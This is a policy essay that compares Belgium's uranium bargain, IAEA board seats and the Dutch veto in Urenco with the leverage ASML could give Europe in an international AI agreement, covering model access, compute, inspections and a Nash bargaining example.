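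At the end of the Second World War, geologists thought uranium was rare and knew of only a few rich deposits, according to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in cold war Morocco*. One was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. On 26 September 1944, about three weeks after Allied troops liberated Brussels, Belgium agreed to supply the United States and Britain with ore containing 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. Its foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the terms to the American ambassador in London (*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*, 1944):

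- The buyers had first refusal on all Congo uranium during the contract and for ten years afterwards.
- Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but it needed both buyers' agreement before using any as a source of energy.
- If the buyers decided to use the ore for commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". This was paragraph 9(a).
- The agreement was a military secret.

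Belgium's obligations began at once, but the buyers' main obligation in return began only when they decided to produce commercial energy. The agreement set no deadline for that decision and no procedure for settling disputes.

#### The American secrecy law

In 1946 Congress banned the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared that adequate international safeguards existed. Most members probably didn't know about the promise to Belgium when they voted. Early in 1947 Spaak asked whether Belgian scientists could come to the United States to research industrial uses. Marshall (1947), the US secretary of state, replied in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium* that the law made this impossible.

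Marshall also accepted a British argument that Belgium had no claim yet. The British read paragraph 9(a) as promising a share in commercial use, not in the research leading up to it, and nobody was using uranium commercially. The wording supports that reading, but accepting it shut Belgium out while the Americans and British were learning to build reactors.

In June 1947 the American ambassador to Belgium, Alan Kirk, told the US Atomic Energy Commission that the Belgians wanted something in return for their ore. Gullion (1947), a State Department official, recorded the meeting in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Spaak had complained that the American law "came into conflict with the 'treaty'". But Kirk was confident that Belgium would honour the contract and wouldn't interfere with prices or deliveries. Washington could therefore leave its promise to Belgium unfulfilled at little risk, much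 as it could later press the Dutch without fearing for its own supply of ASML machines.

The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, was also cautious because many of the processes and installations needed to develop civilian nuclear energy were also needed for bombs. He did not want Kirk to discuss this with Spaak. Someone at the meeting suggested sending Belgium radioactive isotopes early, as a public relations gesture.

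Secrecy made it harder for Belgian ministers to press their claim in public. According to a U.S. State Department record, Prime Minister Eyskens told parliament in August 1949 that no secret treaty existed for delivering uranium to a foreign country. The foreign minister distinguished between a treaty and an "agreement", but after Eyskens's answer the government could hardly complain openly that its partners were slow to keep their side of the deal.

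#### The money and the reactors

Talks on helping Belgium began at the end of 1949. In April 1951 the American and British buyers offered $8 million over four years, on top of the price of the ore. The U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* assumes deliveries of about 10,000 short tons, or 20 million pounds, over that period. The offer therefore added 40 cents a pound, or about 12 percent, to the price of $3.40. The buyers argued that uranium had no commercial market, so its price should follow the cost of production. They also said that they were putting $13 million into the mine and its surroundings, and that their atomic weapons protected Belgium too.

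Belgium replied that pricing by cost made sense only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace. The U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium* cites a calculation by the mining company Union Minière that the buyers paid $2 to $2.50 more per pound for Colorado ore. If that was right, 20 million pounds of Congo ore saved them $40 million to $50 million, at least five times what they were offering.

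The Belgians wanted to collect the money through a higher export tax, which they could impose without anyone's consent. But under the contracts, Union Minière would have to pay the tax unless the buyers agreed to a higher price. The tax also suited the Americans. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives* (1951) records that Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, expected Congress to provide the money more readily if the tax was already in place. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission then approved a settlement that increased the Congo's revenue and gave Belgium technical assistance.

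The two sides also argued over who should benefit. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Congo who spoke for Belgium, said the extra revenue belonged to the Congo, but that some of it could pay for atomic research in Belgium. The British representative, Sir Christopher Steel, did not see how research in Belgium would help the Congo. Nobody at the meeting represented the Congolese. The Dutch and the rest of the EU could have a similar argument over any rights gained through ASML.

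Belgium obtained reactor technology only after Congress replaced the secrecy law in 1954. In June 1955 Belgium and the United States signed an agreement that acknowledged a "special relationship" and promised Belgium terms as good as those of any major uranium supplier except Canada (United Nations Treaty Series, 1956). Belgium would receive the information it needed to build a power reactor, and its engineers could work on the one under construction at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It could also buy uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, far below the level normally used in weapons. The agreement also restrained Belgium by reserving to the United States the right to reprocess the spent fuel, the step that separates out plutonium.

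Britain made a similar agreement with Belgium that November. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955) gave Belgian engineers access to the reactors at Calder Hall. Belgium promised to use its best endeavours to give the joint American-British buying agency first option on 90 percent of its ore in 1956 and 1957, and 75 percent in the next three years.

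The British agreement also gave Belgium a right to buy uranium back, but only if its own supply was running out and the buyers could spare some. Production in Belgium and the Congo had to fall by about 80 percent, and the United States and Britain had to have either converted their military stockpiles to civilian use or fully met their civilian needs. Britain would then have to sell Belgium as much uranium as it had bought under the agreement.

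The reactor that followed was BR3, an 11-megawatt unit imported from the United States and started in 1962. It was the first of its type in Europe, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Belgium*. SCK CEN, the Belgian research centre that ran the reactor, describes it in *BR3* as the prototype for the country's later power stations at Doel and Tihange.

Belgium's loss from the delay was probably smaller than it looks. Lilienthal was right that commercial nuclear power was distant, since Calder Hall and Shippingport began producing electricity only in 1956 and 1957. Belgium lost a chance to learn alongside the plants' builders more than it lost any profits. By 1955, though, the United States was also offering research reactors to many countries that had no uranium to sell. Belgium's ore gave it earlier and fuller access than those countries had, but no say in how the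 buyers used the uranium.

### Seats on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects it to detect diversion to weapons. Its Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Noah Mayhew's 2026 study for VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, traces the board's original composition to a meeting of 12 countries and a larger conference in 1955 and 1956.

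Uranium suppliers were well represented in the International Atomic Energy Agency from the start. An annex to its statute, printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), named 12 states to the commission that prepared the agency's work. Six of them were uranium suppliers without nuclear weapons: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Portugal and South Africa.

The IAEA's statute required the outgoing board to give some seats on the next board to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials", a category that mainly covers natural uranium and thorium. A country could therefore strengthen its claim to a seat through mining as well as reactors.

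The first board had 23 members, chosen under four rules:

1. Five seats went to the most advanced states in the world: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
2. Five went to the most advanced state in each region that the first group did not represent. Australia and South Africa, both uranium suppliers, qualified this way.
3. Two went to producers chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one to a state that supplied technical assistance. No state could hold one of these three seats in the same category two years running.
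4. The agency's full membership elected the other ten.

At least five of the 23 seats therefore went to uranium suppliers without nuclear weapons. They probably got these seats partly because they helped write the statute while the nuclear powers were still buying their ore.

A seat on the board gave its holder one vote. The board decides how much uranium the agency accepts from members, according to the Gesetzblatt der DDR text. It also approves inspection agreements, appoints the director general with the approval of the full membership, and can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the state has broken its commitments. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so Belgium could influence the inspection rules but not block them. The nuclear powers couldn't block them alone either. By contrast, the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States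 and China a veto on its council.

The difficulty of changing the statute protected the producers. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the agency's General Conference and then ratification by two-thirds of the members. Negotiations on a third enlargement of the board ran from 1977 to 1999, according to VCDNP. Even so, an amendment that took effect in 1973 removed the producers' reserved seats. The revised text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR has nine seats for the world's most advanced states and no longer lists producers by name, although it keeps the wording on source materials.

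The rules also protected the seat itself better than any country's claim to it, because the statute has no formula for deciding which state is most advanced. South Africa had a large uranium industry and the most developed nuclear programme in Africa, but in 1977 the board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, amid wide opposition to apartheid.

### The Netherlands in Urenco

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that most reactors and many bombs use. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine has only a small effect, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. The same method can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for weapons.

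Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* recounts how American officials were trying to keep centrifuge technology from spreading in the 1950s. The Netherlands, West Germany and Britain each continued to develop it, and in 1970 they agreed to combine their work. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), based on British and other official documents, shows that Britain chose these two partners partly to weaken France's leading role while Britain was trying to join the Common Market. The Dutch therefore owed their position to Britain's political needs as well as to their own engineers.

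Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 (English text in UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). Each country had the right to an equal share in the joint companies that became Urenco. Each government also had one vote on a Joint Committee, which took all its decisions unanimously.

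An export of centrifuges would work as follows:

1. The proposal goes to the Joint Committee, because the treaty covers exports of equipment, materials and technical information outside the three countries.
2. The Dutch, German and British representatives vote. If any of them refuses, the committee cannot approve the export.
3. The committee can issue a directive, which the joint companies must obey.

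Like Dutch export licensing today, the Dutch veto could stop a transfer but could not force the partners to approve one. Britain and West Germany could also block a Dutch proposal. None of the three could avoid the committee by selling centrifuge enrichment on its own, because the treaty required them to pursue it commercially through the joint companies.

The Dutch also gained a much firmer promise of supply than Belgium had. The joint companies had to try to meet every order for enrichment from customers in the three countries, even if this meant building new capacity. If the companies and other governments didn't provide all the money for this, the customer's country could pay the rest, and the companies then had to fill the order.

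A government could take a dispute to arbitration, unless another party objected on security grounds. The arbitrators decided by majority, with no appeal. After ten years any party could leave with a year's notice, but its obligations on secrecy, inspection and weapons would continue until the parties had arranged to preserve them. Part of the industry was also in the Netherlands, in Almelo.

In return, the Netherlands accepted limits on its own use of the technology. It had to ensure that the collaboration did not help any state without nuclear weapons, including itself, to acquire them. The joint companies could not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons, even in Britain. Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, inspected the Dutch plant, and the IAEA could also inspect it under its agreements with the Netherlands. The Netherlands was therefore both a restrained party and a supplier,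 with a vote on exports and secured access to the product.

This control lasted and eventually extended to nuclear powers outside the partnership. The treaty text in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) shows that the United States signed an agreement with the three governments so that a plant on American soil could use their process. A UK Government text shows that France's nuclear company Areva also needed a treaty with them before it could use Urenco centrifuges. Both countries already knew how to enrich uranium by other means, so the Dutch had no control over their weapons programmes, but they did have a say in the terms on which both could use a better technology.

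The veto did not protect against theft. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from the Dutch plant, according to the National Security Archive. Pakistan used them in a secret enrichment programme, and the technology later spread to Iran and North Korea.

### Where the comparison with lithography fails

With ASML, Europe is in a position more like that of Belgium, whose ore others turned into weapons and fuel, than that of the Dutch in Urenco. Urenco's asset was enrichment itself, the activity that the nuclear order was meant to control, so the Dutch could offer to develop it jointly, under inspection, instead of alone. The closest equivalent in AI would be a share in a company that trains frontier models, whereas ASML is further removed from the activity to be controlled.

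Belgium's ore, however, was much easier to replace than ASML's machines. In 1951 Belgium maintained that Congo uranium had no substitute, but the nuclear powers paid prospectors and mining companies to look elsewhere. By about 1958 Canada was producing 1,190 tons of uranium oxide a month, according to a quarterly report by the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission. The deliveries expected from the Congo in 1951 averaged only about 210 tons a month. Belgium's bargaining position had weakened sharply even before the Congo became independent in 1960. ASML's position should last longer, because a rival would have to do the work of copying an EUV machine and couldn't avoid it through a lucky find.

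Centrifuges also proved easier to copy than EUV machines. The National Security Archive cites an American project in which no more than 15 people built and ran a group of centrifuges within 15 months. The Shenzhen EUV project is larger and has former ASML engineers, but it had not produced a working chip by December 2025.

ASML can also withdraw service from a machine it has delivered, whereas Belgium could not stop uranium ore from being used once it had shipped it. Europe therefore has a better asset than Belgium had in terms of durability and control after sale.

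The Netherlands has much less control over the production of EUV machines than Belgium had over uranium. The United States and Britain helped to reopen the Shinkolobwe mine, with materials promised in 1944 and later with money, but the mine did not depend, as ASML does, on a component that only one foreign factory could make. The limits on where Belgium could sell its uranium came from contracts and agreements it had signed. Washington, by contrast, can block ASML's sales and halt its production of EUV machines without Dutch consent.

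## What Europe could ask for in return

Suppliers in the nuclear order won very different terms, from a vague promise for Belgium to a veto for the Dutch in Urenco. Holder-like status in an AI agreement could vary just as much. It includes at least five rights, which Europe could seek separately.

| Right | What it would give Europe | How a holder could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on the rules | Possibly a veto over limits, inspections and equipment sales | Leave the agreement, or settle matters outside it |
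| Guaranteed access to frontier models | Use of models that Europe does not train | Order the developer to cut Europe off, which takes hours |
| A reserved share of compute on European soil | Chips within reach of European governments | Stop supplying new chips and wait for the old ones to age |
| A role in inspections | Its own knowledge of whether holders are cheating | Refuse entry, which would look like cheating |
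| A share in a joint project | Skills, part-ownership and perhaps a copy of the results | Start a separate national project |

### A vote on the rules

Europe could ask for a seat on the Executive Council proposed in MIRI's draft treaty. In their introduction to the treaty, Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council, and control of ASML is an obvious example of such leverage. It would strengthen Europe's request but would not entitle Europe to a seat, because the treaty text names only the United States and China as members and sets no criteria for other states to qualify. The commentary leaves membership to negotiation.

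A seat would be valuable because the council makes its main decisions by consensus. A European member could block a budget, an inspection or the choice of the agreement's chief administrator. It could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day, including changes to the training ceiling.

The United States and China would be reluctant to give anyone else that power. Scher and colleagues argue for a small council because a larger one would find it harder to change the rules. Admitting a member would presumably require consensus too, so the United States could not promise Europe a seat unless China agreed.

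Europe could also ask for a lesser right in the draft, which lets the council invite selected states to its deliberations. Those states may join the debate and see sensitive information but cannot vote. This would be better than the consultation the Dutch have had in Washington, because Europe would be present where the decisions are made. But the council could stop inviting Europe at any time. A full seat would be much safer, since the consensus rule would probably let Europe block its own removal.

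### Access to models and the order of June 2026

In early June 2026, the EU and Anthropic agreed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so defenders want it before attackers have a similar model.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it involved a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality,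 so it switched off both models for everyone.

The European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its commissioner for tech sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity, "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

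On 26 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. He said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

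The EU's agreement with Anthropic offered no protection, because the company had to obey the order. A guarantee of access would therefore need to bind the US government as well as the developer.

The order is weaker evidence of how Washington would treat Europe in a dispute over ASML. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks the US government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. The immediate damage to Europe was also small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their work.

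A suspension aimed only at Europe could last longer than the June order, which also cut off American customers and Anthropic's foreign engineers and so gave Washington strong reasons to end it. If developers learn to separate users by nationality, Washington could cut off Europeans with much less harm to itself.

Europe could ask for something harder to withdraw, such as a copy of each model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that a computer needs to run the model). Washington could not remotely switch off a copy on European-controlled servers. Washington would probably refuse, because each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the weights. But a copy would be especially valuable under an agreement that stopped frontier training, since newer models would not soon make it obsolete.

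The value of access depends on how far ahead the best models are. Frederike, who writes a newsletter on European technology policy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that other models match the frontier after three to four months on average. If that is right, guaranteed access would give most businesses only a few months' head start. It would be worth more to cyber defenders, or if the leading models began to speed up their own development.

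### Compute on European soil

The Europe 2031 project wants Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031. Frederike calculates that this would mean expanding data centre capacity from about 2 gigawatts to 55, based on the project's forecast of demand. Those data centres would use around 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. At the earlier figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the extra 53 gigawatts would cost about $2.7 trillion.

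No bargain over ASML would bring in that much money. Europe could realistically get a right to buy a set share of the chips, but it would have to find the money and electricity itself. Even 5 gigawatts would cost $250 billion. The right would still be worth having if chips stayed scarce. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a direct competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity, according to Shamir.

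Chips in a European data centre are hard for a foreign government to take back. The draft treaty would make it harder still, because its technical body would have to approve every transfer. But a foreign government may not need to move the chips if it controls the company that runs them. A reader of Shamir's article pointed out that the June order bound Anthropic wherever its servers were. The Commission similarly worries that foreign law could still disrupt "sovereign" cloud services from American companies, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

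Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, replies that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). That would give Europe another threat but not a working model. Reserved compute protects Europe best if European companies own the chips and have their own models to run on them, even if those models are a little behind the frontier.

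### Inspections and a joint project

Under the draft treaty, only American and Chinese inspectors would approve the larger training runs. Europe could ask to send its own inspectors, with the same access to training code and data. It needs that information to enforce the treaty, because it can't decide when to stop ASML's deliveries if it learns of a breach only when one side accuses the other.

This may be the easiest of the five rights to win. The holders would give up no chips and no control over the rules, and each might trust a European inspector more than one from its rival. In exchange, Europe could offer ASML's records of where its machines are and how they run. The main objection would be that more inspectors might leak more secrets. Although a holder could expel European inspectors in a day, everyone would notice the expulsion.

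The value of a share in a joint project depends on what the agreement allows. The draft treaty bans frontier training, so there would be no frontier project to share. If an agreement instead put all frontier development into one supervised project, a share could be the most valuable right Europe could ask for. European staff would learn how to build the models, and they would keep that knowledge even if a holder later left.

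Europe could also start a project with other middle powers. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that these countries pool their resources, because they become dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems and may fall behind if they don't. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* counts more than €20 billion of planned EU computing capacity towards such a project. Five American technology companies expect to spend over $700 billion in 2026, roughly thirty times as much, and Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can hope to match their spending. A joint project might still give its members a usable model if they lose access to American or Chinese ones, which would help them in negotiations.

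### A bargaining example

How many of these rights Europe could win depends partly on what each side would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate the outcome in 1950:

1. Work out what each side gets if the talks fail. This is its fallback.
2. For every possible division, work out how much each side gains over its fallback.
3. Choose the division for which the product of the two gains is largest.

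The product is small if either side gains almost nothing, so the method favours equal gains. If the two sides are dividing a fixed total, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains. Suppose cooperation on lithography is worth 100 to Washington and Europe together. With w and e as their fallbacks:

Washington's share = w + (100 − w − e) / 2

Europe's share = e + (100 − w − e) / 2

The numbers below are purely illustrative.

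| Situation | Washington's fallback | Europe's fallback | Left to divide | Washington gets | Europe gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Washington can compel Europe | 70 | −10 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Washington can compel Europe, but the whole EU would retaliate | 40 | −10 | 70 | 75 | 25 |

In the second case, Washington can use its export rules to get most of what it wants, while Europe ends up worse off than if nobody had asked it for anything. Europe still gets 10, because voluntary cooperation has some value to Washington. The threat of joint retaliation would make compulsion less attractive and raise Europe's share from 10 to 25, even if Europe never carried it out.

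The third case is favorable to Europe because it assumes that Europe loses nothing by retaliating. If Europe lost 20, its fallback would drop to −30 and its share to 15. If it lost 30, as much as Washington, its share would return to 10. A threat to retaliate therefore improves Europe's share only if carrying it out would hurt Washington more than Europe. Washington also has to believe the threat. If it put the chance of retaliation at only 50%, its expected fallback would be 55 and Europe would get 17.5.

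Europe could also improve its fallback. If access to other models raised that fallback from −10 to 10, Europe's share under compulsion would double to 20 without any retaliation. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does. Relying on them would bring other risks, but having the option would make an American cut-off less of a threat.

Nash's method assumes both sides will keep the deal. It also leaves out China, whose consent Europe would need for a seat on the council.

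### Why a holder might break its promise

A holder may sincerely promise Europe access and later no longer need to keep the promise, which economists call a commitment problem. In the example, Europe gets 25 because its retaliation would reduce Washington's fallback to 40. If that fallback returned to 70 because ASML had delivered the machines or an American company had developed a substitute, Washington could reopen the deal and leave Europe with only 10. Europe should therefore expect to lose 15 of its 25 unless Washington would lose at least 15 by breaking the promise.

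Access is especially vulnerable because the provider has to keep supplying it, whereas a delivered machine keeps working for years. Frederike argues that an American guarantee would be worthless if Washington kept it only when doing so required no sacrifice. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a middle power commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access. This makes the problem worse, because the middle power gives up its alternatives first and then depends on the superpower's goodwill.

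#### Releasing machines and service in stages

Europe could release machines, spare parts and software a few months at a time, as long as its access continued. Washington would then lose future supplies if it broke the deal.

In the same example, this could work if Washington expects to need ASML for long enough. Suppose Washington gets 75 a year while the deal lasts. If it breaks the deal, it gets the full 100 for one year, because Europe has already delivered that year's supplies, and 40 a year after that. It gains 25 once and loses 35 in every later year in which it still needs ASML. If it cares about later years as much as the present, it should keep the deal as long as it expects to need ASML for at least about nine months after that first year.

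Without EU retaliation, Washington would get 70 a year after breaking the deal, so it would lose only 5 a year. Keeping the deal would then be worthwhile only if Washington expected to depend on ASML for at least five more years. Staged releases are therefore no substitute for joint retaliation, and they weaken as the end of ASML's monopoly approaches.

Pressure through ASML would also take effect slowly. Europeans lost Fable 5 within hours and got it back after 19 days. Halting machine deliveries would have no effect in that time, and if 3 percent of unserviced machines failed every month, only about 2 percent would fail in 19 days. Staged releases might deter a permanent cut-off, but they could do little about a short one.

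Exchanging machines for access also works against an agreement that limits AI, because each new machine adds to the supply of AI chips. Parts and routine servicing are better suited to staged release, since they keep existing factories running without expanding them. For American factories, though, the EU's general licence would again be an obstacle to staging the release.

#### Other safeguards

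Europe could ask for independent arbitration, as the Dutch have in Urenco. But a party to the Urenco treaty can block arbitration on security grounds, and Washington also justified the June order on security grounds. Washington is unlikely to sign an AI agreement without the same exception, and that exception would leave Europe's access unprotected when it mattered most.

The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to resolve disputes over AI export controls before they escalate. Such a group might have explained or shortened the June order, but it could not have overruled it. The safest rights need no further cooperation from the holder, such as chips that European companies own, copies of models and knowledge from a joint project, but these are also the rights that holders have the most reason to refuse.

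### Europe 2031 and its critics

Europe 2031, a fictional scenario by a group of European AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, came out on 11 June 2026, the day before the order to Anthropic. In the scenario, Washington does not restrict Europe's access to frontier models until 2029.

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) outlines a scenario in which ASML is central. In 2028 Washington forces the Dutch to stop exporting older DUV machines to China. Other EU countries offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. In 2029 the United States rations computing power by country and halves what American cloud companies supply to most of Europe. The EU tries to retaliate with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, nicknamed the "trade bazooka", but too few governments vote for it. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to cut off Europe's computing power. Europe can become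 an American protectorate, turn to China or face isolation.

The real dispute over the MATCH Act has gone somewhat better for the Dutch so far, since five other EU governments backed them in November. But backing them in a meeting is much easier than voting for retaliation, which the EU has not yet had to do.

The authors recommend that Europe build up its bargaining power early. The Netherlands, Germany and France would form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something the AI industry needs, and together they could demand access to frontier models or insist on safer ones. The authors think the coalition's most important role might be mediating between the United States and China. Europe would also invite American companies to build data centres there in return for guaranteed access.

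With Japan's chip equipment and South Korea's memory, the coalition would be much stronger than the EU alone. It would also be small, so it wouldn't have to win over 27 governments. But neither country is likely to risk American protection to secure Europe's access to AI.

Frederike points out that the members would also be competing with one another. Chips are scarce, so a data centre in Europe may mean one fewer in Canada or Japan. Frederike adds that the plot undermines the authors' advice. In it, Washington rations computing power in 2029 as a routine response to scarcity, and a negotiated guarantee would have come under pressure at the same time.

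Other critics object to the data centres. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that building them with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security". He would rather strengthen Europe's position in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that copying the American approach of building huge autonomous models would be dangerous. An agreement to restrain AI would address Uuk's worry but also limit what Europe could do with the extra computing power.

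Frederike's broader objection is that frontier access may not be worth what Europe would give up for it. If models become interchangeable, or if free ones stay good enough, Europe can get what it needs without a guarantee. Juijn, however, told Science|Business that if computing power becomes very scarce, American companies will have little reason to keep serving Europe at all.

Europeans who want guaranteed access also disagree about how to get it. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute favours contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin thinks Europe must build its own models because Washington can switch off American ones at any time. The June order supports Rieck's argument against relying on contracts, but Röttger is probably right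 that Europe can't match the best American models soon. Europe could pursue both approaches, since even an adequate model of its own would give it more bargaining power when negotiating access to better American ones.

### Who in Europe would gain

The Netherlands would bear much of the cost of using ASML as leverage, while any rights might go to the whole EU. It produces about 6 percent of the EU's economic output, so it would get roughly 6 percent of any benefit shared in proportion to output. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a deal costs the EU 10, of which the Dutch bear 6, and brings benefits worth 50. The EU as a whole would gain 40, but the Dutch would get benefits worth about 3 and so lose about 3 overall.

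| | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Other EU members | 47 | 4 | 43 |
| Whole EU | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A deal that is excellent for the EU as a whole could therefore be bad for the Dutch. The other members could easily afford to compensate them, but each would prefer the others to pay. The members would also have to agree on compensation in advance, because the Dutch would have little left to bargain with once they had used ASML as leverage.

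Others would be harmed too. Germany's Zeiss and TRUMPF would lose orders, and France's Mistral might face limits. The countries closest to Russia would suffer most if Washington weakened its security guarantees, and China could again retaliate against carmakers.

The benefits would also be uneven. Data centres would go where there is land and electricity, which may not be in the Netherlands, and access to models would help the countries that use AI most. A seat on the Executive Council would be the hardest to share. The Dutch might put their own interests first if they held it. An EU seat would require member governments to agree on how to vote, and disagreements could leave Europe unable to use its veto.

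Washington could exploit these differences by offering rights to only some EU countries. The limits on AI chip exports that it announced in January 2025 already treated most of western Europe, including the Netherlands, better than much of eastern Europe. Washington would concede far less by guaranteeing access to the Dutch alone than to the whole EU, and the Dutch government might prefer that guarantee to a small share of a European deal.

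But a Dutch government that accepted such an offer would probably lose the support of the rest of the EU. Without the threat of joint retaliation, it could do little to stop Washington from withdrawing the access later.
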